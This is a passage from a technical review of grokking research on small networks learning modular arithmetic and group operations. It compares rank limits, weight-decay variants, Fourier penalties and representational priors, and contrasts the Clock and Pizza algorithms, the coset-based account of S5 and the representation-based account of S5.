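| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

Writing the matrix as a product slowed generalization in the transformer compared with unmodified networks, which reached 95% test accuracy at step 10,500. Mehendale and Chopra suggest that the transformer's weight decay of 1 makes the nuclear-norm penalty strong, while the MLP's weight decay of 0.01 makes it negligible.

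Limiting W_in to 32 directions made no clear difference, and tighter limits delayed generalization or made it less reliable. When W_E was limited, 15 of 20 runs did not generalize. The means leave out runs that never generalized, so the low values in rows with failures are not evidence of a speed-up. The results for W_E at 32 and 24 are in the opposite order from what a simple effect of rank would produce, which suggests that chance has a large effect with only five runs per limit. A long delay is also hard to distinguish from a permanent block, because the full-rank control took 18,050 steps to generalize and the study's main runs trained for 25,000.

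There is no sign that the transformer generalized late because its rank had to fall first. Limiting the rank of W_E to 16 leaves twice as many directions as the finished solution needs, yet no network with this limit generalized. This may be because a network needs spare directions while its frequencies compete. Sixteen directions can hold only eight complete frequencies at a time, so fewer candidates can compete.

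Low rank is also unnecessary at the moment of generalization, at least in the MLP. In the full-rank products, which generalized fastest, the effective rank of the first layer dipped to 77 around step 333, rose to its maximum of 106 at the onset of generalization, and fell again only afterwards.

### Penalties that lower the rank

A penalty can lower the rank without capping it or factoring the matrix. Mehendale and Chopra added the nuclear norm of the MLP's first layer, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. With a coefficient of 10⁻⁷, the effective rank at step 11,500 was 78.5, compared with 115.9 without the penalty. The network generalized later, at step 16,200 instead of 12,700. A coefficient three times larger prevented learning, and one about three times smaller had almost no effect.

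The penalty also shrinks the weights, and this MLP's weights have to grow considerably before it can fit the data. The delay may therefore come from the smaller weights rather than the lower rank. A run with the same weight norm but no rank penalty would help separate the two effects.

Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, reports the opposite result with a related method. Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, while low-rank decay subtracts the same amount from each. With singular values of 1 and 0.1, ordinary decay of 10% gives 0.9 and 0.09, so the second is still a tenth of the first. Subtracting 0.09 from each gives 0.91 and 0.01, which almost removes the weaker direction.

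Li's argument for low-rank decay concerns networks that normalize their internal vectors, where shrinking a weight matrix can leave a layer's output unchanged. Once such a network has memorized its training data and the loss gradient has almost vanished, ordinary decay can only rescale the matrix, while low-rank decay can still change the relative sizes of its entries. Li acknowledges that this is an idealization, because real training takes finite steps and some parts of the network aren't normalized. Truong concludes that weight decay compresses the rank with or without normalization, though normalization changes how it does so.

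Li trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, normalizing the query and key vectors. With low-rank decay, test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps, while with ordinary decay it was still below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3 within 500 steps under low-rank decay, but stayed at about 25 under ordinary decay. Low-rank decay also let networks generalize from less training data.

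This is the best evidence that lowering the rank can help, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- Li applied ordinary decay to the embedding and unembedding as well, but low-rank decay only to the attention and MLP matrices. The two groups therefore differ in which matrices shrink.
- The strongest decay in the sweep was 0.05, compared with 1 in the standard transformer, so ordinary decay may have done badly because it was weak.
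- Li describes the work as preliminary, asks for results from multiple seeds, and says that it does not establish a causal link between falling rank and generalization.

The choice of matrices also matters, because the query matrices in Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers ended with very low rank whether or not the network generalized.

Li's result doesn't directly contradict theirs. Low-rank decay acts on a network with normalization, and the loss can rebuild a direction that turns out to be useful, while a rank limit prevents this from the start. A fair test would compare low-rank decay on W_in and W_E in the standard transformer with ordinary decay on the same matrices at its usual strength.

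### Pushing towards Fourier structure

Many algorithms are compatible with low norm and low rank, so a penalty on Fourier coefficients is more specific because it favors particular patterns. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, added an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients in the embedding and unembedding. For a fixed total power, this sum is smallest when a single coefficient holds all the power. With a total power of 1, the sum is 1 for a single coefficient and about 10.6 when 112 coefficients share the power equally.

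Modular arithmetic models trained up to three times faster with the penalty. This is the most direct test of Fourier sparsity, because the penalty acts on the same coefficients that the Gini coefficient and the IPR summarize.

The penalty also lowers the norm, because it becomes smaller when all the coefficients shrink, and the rank, because a matrix with fewer frequencies has lower rank. A smaller norm alone could produce a speed-up of this size, since the MLP of Truong and colleagues generalized 2.7 times faster when they held its norm 15% below the usual value. To isolate the effect of the Fourier structure, one could fix the total norm and apply the same L1 penalty in the Fourier basis and in a random basis.

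Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, used controls of this kind, but acted on the network's internal vectors instead of its weights. Howe trained the standard transformer design on addition modulo 97 and added a second loss that pulls together the vectors of training pairs in the same group and pushes apart those from different groups. The groups can be based on the true answer, a + b, or on something else. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) tested two more groupings. The table combines the results of both papers for runs of up to 50,000 epochs, with generalization defined as sustained test accuracy of at least 95%.

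| Pairs that the extra loss groups together | Runs that generalized | Median speed compared with no extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 10 of 10 | – |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times faster at the highest strength, slower at the others |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 | Slower |
| (a, b) with (b, a) | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times faster |
| a in the same block of ten, and b too | 1 of 15 | – |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | – |

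The difference between grouping by a − b and grouping at random is the most informative result. Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but it needs the same waves of a and b, combined with a different sign. Most of the networks grouped this way still generalized. Dalal and colleagues offer some independent support, because they found that models trained on both addition and subtraction use the same Fourier spectrum for the two tasks.

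Random groups can only be memorized, so their failure might just show that the extra loss was too difficult. The blocks of ten test this explanation, because they are about the same size as the true groups and form a regular pattern that a network can learn. The waves used for addition don't express that pattern well, however, and only one of these 15 networks generalized. So regularity isn't enough, and the extra loss has to be compatible with the waves.

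These experiments show that an extra loss favoring patterns incompatible with the Fourier algorithm can stop networks from learning it, and that one favoring compatible patterns can speed up learning under some conditions. They do not show that networks need an extra loss to find the right structure, since all ten networks without one generalized. Grouping by the true answer made generalization less reliable.

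The link to the weights is also indirect, because Howe did not force the Fourier sparsity itself. Grouping by the true answer made the embedding's Fourier power concentrate earlier than in the other conditions, and every network that put more than 80% of this power into its top eight frequencies generalized. But the extra loss could have helped through other features of the internal vectors.

### Norm and structure in the same network

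Howe's extra loss, when grouping by the true answer, also raised the total norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To test whether the norm explained the results, Howe recorded it throughout training in these networks and imposed the same values on networks trained with the ordinary loss. None of the 15 control networks generalized. Their scores grew very large, and their embeddings never developed concentrated Fourier power.

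The extra loss therefore helped networks generalize at norms where ordinary training failed, but the high norm hindered it. When Howe held the norm at 45, all ten networks with the true grouping generalized, with a median speed-up of 8.6. The follow-up study held the norm at about 45 without the extra loss, and those networks were just as fast, so the speed-up at this norm came from the clamp alone rather than from combining a low norm with the right structure.

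Each additional 10 units of norm made generalization at least 31 times slower with the ordinary loss, but only 1.22 times slower with the true grouping. Howe used only three networks per norm, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. At norms of about 35 to 40 and below, however, networks with the true grouping stalled, while those with the ordinary loss generalized within hundreds of epochs.

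The delay law of Truong and colleagues therefore describes networks that receive no information about the task's structure. In such networks, the norm affects how soon the network generalizes, mostly by changing the size of the scores. A network can have a low norm without having learned anything useful, because the norm contains no information about addition. The norm matters much less once training favours the Fourier structure, which does contain information about the task.

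The timing of the push also matters. When Howe applied the true grouping only for the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalized, at a median of 2.7 times the usual speed. Applying it throughout training gave a speed-up of only 1.25 times, and two of the ten networks did not generalize. A 2,000-epoch push starting at epoch 2,000 gave a speed-up of 2.1 times. Early structure had a lasting effect, while a longer push gave the norm more time to grow.

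Rank has no comparable role in the controlled experiments. Limiting it did not make either the MLP or the transformer generalize earlier, and the MLP could generalize while its effective rank was at its highest. Rank does fall sharply in the standard transformer, but this is best understood as accompanying the change to the Fourier algorithm. Li's results leave open whether a softer constraint on rank can speed up that change in networks with normalization.

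## What a pattern in the weights says about the algorithm

When a few frequencies dominate an embedding, the network can use those waves to add in more than one way, depending on its attention heads and MLP. The embedding alone therefore doesn't show that the network adds by Fourier multiplication. A network can also add with waves even if its matrices look dense.

### Two ways to use a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention. Constant attention gives every position the same weight whatever the inputs, so the MLP receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings. The example network of each kind learned to add and placed the numbers on circles, one circle per frequency, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used different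 algorithms.

*The Clock and the Pizza* calls Fourier multiplication the Clock. The algorithm combines the points for a and b into one at angle w(a+b), where w = 2πk/P, and this new point is always at distance 1 from the centre. Attention can perform the multiplication this requires.

The other algorithm, the Pizza, starts with the midpoint between the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

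½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. Its distance from the centre is r = |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Its angle is half the required angle, plus half a turn when cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative.

Absolute values solve both problems. For every angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t. Subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates therefore gives roughly r cos(w(a+b)), and doing the same with the axes turned by an eighth of a turn gives roughly r sin(w(a+b)). Two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output step is the same as in the Clock, so the scores are:

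Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), approximately

Four pairs that all add up to 1 modulo 7 show the difference, using frequency 1 alone.

| Pair | Difference a − b | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| (3, 5) | −2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| (2, 6) | −4 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

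If the two points are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the Pizza algorithm barely separates the answers. The network then needs other frequencies to distinguish the answers for those pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100%.

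The constant-attention network had three more circles, each at twice the frequency of one of the main ones. These extra circles help with the nearly opposite pairs. All six circles together gave 100% accuracy, but the extra three alone gave only 16.7%. A frequency can therefore be clearly visible in an embedding and still contribute little, like the sixth frequency in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

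### Which measurements separate them

W_E contains the same cosine and sine lists in both algorithms, and so does the output step. The Gini coefficient, the IPR and the rank of these matrices therefore can't separate the Clock from the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues used two other measures:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients match. The value was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.
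- **Distance irrelevance** takes the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, averages it over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mainly on a − b. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

Both measures require running the network on inputs, and distance irrelevance uses every pair in the table, including the test pairs. But using data doesn't guarantee that a measure can distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. The restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues also uses every pair, but it keeps only the average of the Pizza's extra factor, which is 2/π, or about 0.64. The resulting scores, 0.64 · cos(w(a+b−c)), have the same form as the Clock's, so the restricted loss can be low for either algorithm.

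Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two extremes. As they strengthened the attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at higher attention strengths. Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of the one-layer ones and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed the test for circular embeddings.

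### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) counters that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. The paper models this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no such divisors, but a wave of one frequency still narrows the answer down to the numbers near its peaks (an "approximate coset"), and a few frequencies together leave only one candidate.

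Their main evidence comes from the first layer of neurons. In MLPs and both kinds of transformer, a neuron's input before the ReLU is close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. They trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. Over a large part of this range, accuracy did not fall in any of the ten networks. In deeper layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves in a + b.

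The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. According to an approximate argument that assumes random frequencies, ln P of them give a reasonable margin about half the time. For P = 113, ln P is 4.7, close to the five key frequencies of the standard transformer. In networks with a trainable embedding, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus, for moduli into the thousands.

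This evidence supports a common template, but it doesn't remove the distinction Zhong and colleagues drew. McCracken and colleagues themselves acknowledge that very different circuits can carry out the template, and almost any network that combines waves of several frequencies would fit it.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They reanalyzed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs for a single frequency, and the inputs formed the Pizza's disc of midpoints. In hundreds of other networks, the neurons of both architectures usually responded most strongly when a was close to b. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' two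 measures always separated the architectures.

In the same study, gradient symmetricity still differed considerably between the two groups on average, and some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention responded to products of waves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, which suggests that the disagreement is partly about degree. They also trained on 90% of the pairs with very weak weight decay, so their results may not apply to the standard transformer, where two attention heads computed the products that the Clock needs.

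Part of the difference is visible in the weights of an MLP. Multiplying the first-layer weights by the embedding gives each neuron's two waves, one for a and one for b, and their starting points. If the two starting points are equal, the neurons respond only to midpoints. In MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side, the starting points differed, and each frequency took up four directions instead of two. This calculation is not enough for networks with ordinary attention, because the neurons' inputs also depend on attention proportions that vary from pair to pair.

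### Sparse neurons in dense matrices

A low sparsity score is also weak evidence that a network does not use waves. The MLP of He and colleagues generalizes while using all 11 available frequencies. The multiplication MLP of Mehendale and Chopra also generalizes, though it takes about 45 of its 48 frequencies to account for 99% of the first layer's power.

Suppose that each of He and colleagues' 512 neurons settles on one of the 11 frequencies at random, and that all the neurons are equally strong. The expected scores before and after training are then:

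| Score | Random starting weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| IPR of the whole matrix | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Gini coefficient of the whole matrix (powers) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average IPR of a neuron | 0.17 | 1 |

The matrix scores barely change, while every neuron turns into a pure wave.

A high score for each neuron doesn't show that the neurons add correctly, because the starting points of their waves also have to fit together. In the networks that He and colleagues trained on the full table, each output wave's starting point was twice that of the input wave, and the starting points within each frequency were evenly spaced around the circle. One can check both patterns without running the network.

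With squared activations, these patterns determine the scores. The unwanted waves cancel, and each frequency contributes a multiple of

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Pizza's score with its extra factor squared. Its sum over all frequencies peaks at c = a + b and has two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b, which is why He and colleagues call it a flawed indicator of the correct answer. The correct answer still scores highest for every pair, because no two numbers are nearly opposite each other at every frequency. In this simple network, the weights alone nearly identify the algorithm, but only because theory specifies which relations to look for.

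The number of frequencies a network uses depends partly on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with 1,024 neurons per layer on moduli from 59 to 66. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks used nearly all the available frequencies, whose number is about half the modulus. Networks with either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer used far fewer. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. A dense matrix may therefore reflect the network's design more than its progress.

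### Multiplication modulo 7

Fourier sparsity also depends on the order of the numbers. Multiplication modulo 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Every nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

When numbers are written as powers of 3 modulo 7, multiplying two of them adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, 4 and 5 have exponents 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, which matches 4 × 5 = 20 ≡ 6 (mod 7). Fourier multiplication over the exponents therefore works for every number except 0, which is not a power of 3.

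Suppose that a network's embedding uses a single frequency over the exponents, with one row for the cosine of the exponent's angle and one for the sine. In the usual order of the numbers, the rows are:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine row | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sine row | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

The ordinary Fourier transform modulo 7 then gives the following powers:

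| Frequency | Cosine row | Sine row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 2.00 |

The three frequencies have equal total power, so the Gini coefficient is 0 and the IPR is 1/3, the lowest possible values. If column 0 is left out and the others are put in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the same matrix has all its power at one frequency and an IPR of 1.

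The spectrum is flat because every ordinary frequency matches the embedding equally well. A wave of frequency k at the number n has the same value as a wave of frequency 1 at kn. Multiplying every number by k adds a constant to every exponent, which shifts the embedding's two waves along the exponents without changing their combined strength. The same argument applies to any prime modulus, which could explain the flat spectra that Furuta and colleagues found for multiplication. In Sivasankar's comparison of bases, the choice of order changed whether structure appeared before or after grokking.

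This matrix has rank 2 in either order, and its two directions could help to find the right order. In the plane they span, the nonzero numbers lie on a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so a plot would show the order to someone who did not know about powers of 3. In a real network, this would be harder because several frequencies overlap and the singular value decomposition can blend them.

### Permutations and other groups

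Modular addition is only one example of a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied seven groups. Their main example was S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five items, combined by making one rearrangement after the other. Because the order matters, no single circle can represent this operation.

For such groups, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to a representation by 2 × 2 rotation matrices, whose entries are cosines and sines.

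Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them in the MLP, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is highest when c = ab. For rotations it equals 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

In the main network, two representations accounted for almost all of the embeddings. The sign representation assigns +1 or −1 to each element, and the standard representation assigns a 4 × 4 matrix. Together they have 17 entries, which matches the embeddings' rank of 17 out of a possible 120. Removing the standard representation of the product from the MLP's activations raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than uniform guessing. The set of representations learned varied between random seeds.

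*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated this set-up for S5 and found a different explanation. A coset here is a set of rearrangements that share a property, such as moving item 1 to position 5. The first rearrangement moves item 1 to some intermediate position, and the second moves the item in some position to position 5. Together they move item 1 to position 5 exactly when these two positions match. Stander and colleagues found neurons that assign a value to each position for one input and the opposite value for the other, so the two contributions cancel only if the positions match. With 25 pairs of item and final position, such neurons can identify every element of S5.

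A spectrum over representations can't settle this dispute, because neurons that detect cosets would concentrate their power on the standard representation just as neurons that multiply matrices would. These cosets are defined by where particular items end up, and the functions that depend only on that span a 17-dimensional space, with a basis made up of a constant and the 16 matrix entries of the standard representation.

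Wu, Jaburi and colleagues combined the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They found that the weights use irreducible representations, but that each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the representation only rearranges. For the standard representation, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Such a set produces the discrete values that Stander and colleagues had noticed.

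Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into programs that take a network's weights and compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation should give a high guarantee faster than trying every input. This is a much stricter test than checking for a sparse spectrum. The program based on their own explanation ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on S5. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

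### The knowledge a reading requires

Reading a circuit from weights requires a basis suited to the task and a choice of what to measure, since a whole matrix and a single neuron can give opposite results. It also requires a hypothesis about the computation that is specific enough to predict how different matrices are related, for example that the output phases are twice the input phases. If the network uses ordinary attention, one probably has to run it as well.

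Rank can be measured without this knowledge, but it reveals less about the algorithm. A rank of 16 could come from eight frequencies in modular addition or from one four-dimensional representation of S5. A low rank suggests that the solution is compact and indicates which directions to examine. The norm does neither, because it measures only the overall size of the weights.

Nanda and colleagues did not expect their specific measures to carry over to larger models on realistic tasks. They had studied small transformers that solve a simple task with a single circuit. Even that analysis took a great deal of manual work, and they called for more automation. Chughtai and colleagues reproduced the pattern on S5, where the restricted loss began to fall before the network grokked, but they first had to identify the representations that the network used. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict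 when the jump would come, because they had no theory that gave a critical value at which the network starts to generalize.
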